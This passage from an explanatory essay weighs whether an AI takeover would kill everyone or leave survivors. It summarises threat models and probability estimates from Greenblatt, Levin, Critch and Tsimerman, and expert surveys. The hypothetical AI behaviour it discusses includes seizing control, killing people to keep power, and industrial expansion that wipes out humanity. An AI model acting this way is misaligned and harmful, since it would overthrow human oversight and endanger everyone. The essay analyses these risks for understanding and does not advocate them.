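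The scenario is a better explanation of how billions of people could die than of how everyone could. It ends with the death of most of the remaining people, and machines might have little use for many of the mountains, forests and coasts where survivors could live by herding, foraging or fishing. To cause extinction, the machine economy would have to spread to those places too, or make them uninhabitable through heat or pollution.

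In a 2026 post, the writer John Clark Levin argues that people would resist desperately if industrial growth threatened to kill them. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too powerful, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore thinks an AI is unlikely to kill billions by accident and leave the others alone. Resistance makes accidental extinction less likely, but it could also give an AI a new motive to kill.

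Critch and Tsimerman also describe a war in which nations programme fleets of drones to retaliate automatically. The drones keep fighting as the people they were supposed to defend die out. Premise 4 could fail in such a war even if no AI aimed at extinction, because the killing can continue without people. But a few people survive this war too, so extinction would require a further step.

### Would an AI in control leave survivors?

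The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He argues that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. That growth might go as far as boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials.

But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain in space. Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. It might care slightly about people, or expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing humanity.

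He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%. He allows a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient, was competing with other AIs, or never got round to acting on such a low priority. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of roughly 70% that a weak motive exists and protects people from industrial growth.

| Cause of extinction after an AI takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
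|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| Killing during the takeover or to keep power | 5% |
| A specific wish to kill people | 4% |
| All causes, within 300 years | about 25% |

Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after an AI takeover, on average. He calls his essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He also defines death unusually, counting people as dead if an AI changes them drastically against their will.

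The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care even slightly, which nobody can measure. A commenter on the essay puts that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, lowers the chance that a weak motive protects people from about 70% to 10%.

The size and dispersal of the human population play almost no part in this reasoning. They might affect how many people die during the takeover, but survival afterwards depends on the AI's motives. If Greenblatt is right that people would probably survive, it is because the AI would not need to kill them and sparing them would take few resources. An AI might spare a single town as easily as a scattered population.

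Levin expects far more deaths if an AI takes over, about 89% of people on average. Counting scenarios without a takeover as well, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI will kill less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers both extinction and the survival of a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions, which he does not estimate separately.

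He expects such extreme outcomes partly because societies can limit the damage from a disaster only until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, for example, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once patients overwhelm them. An army can similarly protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. This explains how a limited disaster could suddenly kill most people, but not how it would reach those who had never depended on hospitals or armies.

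Levin also compares an AI attack to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. But the passengers on an airliner are all in one place and suffer the same impact, so the analogy leaves out the dispersal that is supposed to protect humanity. The analogy would fit an AI powerful enough to reach every settlement, and Levin expects a rapidly improving superintelligence to be that powerful. The main dispute is whether one could be.

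Older forecasts also gave extinction a much lower probability than a lesser catastrophe. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The paper reports lower figures, 2% and 0.4%, for the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events.

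Dividing one median by the other suggests that both groups gave an AI catastrophe about a 20–25% chance of ending in extinction. This is a rough estimate because the two medians may come from different people. The forecasts also date from just before the release of ChatGPT.

### What experts thought in late 2026

Several prominent researchers gave higher estimates in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

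Other warnings concern loss of control, which people might survive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports a November warning from Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks. Jurkovic wrote that humanity faced roughly even odds of being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 unless AI developers deliberately slowed down. His figure combines extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from it how likely he thinks it is that anyone would survive.

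Experts still disagree widely about how likely doom is. The estimates that Axios collected in September 2026 include 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton and LeCun both describe such figures as wild guesses.

Despite this disagreement, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Vermeer (2025) argued that AI development should not be shut down, because people value its benefits and the risk of extinction is highly uncertain, but he supported investment in AI safety research.
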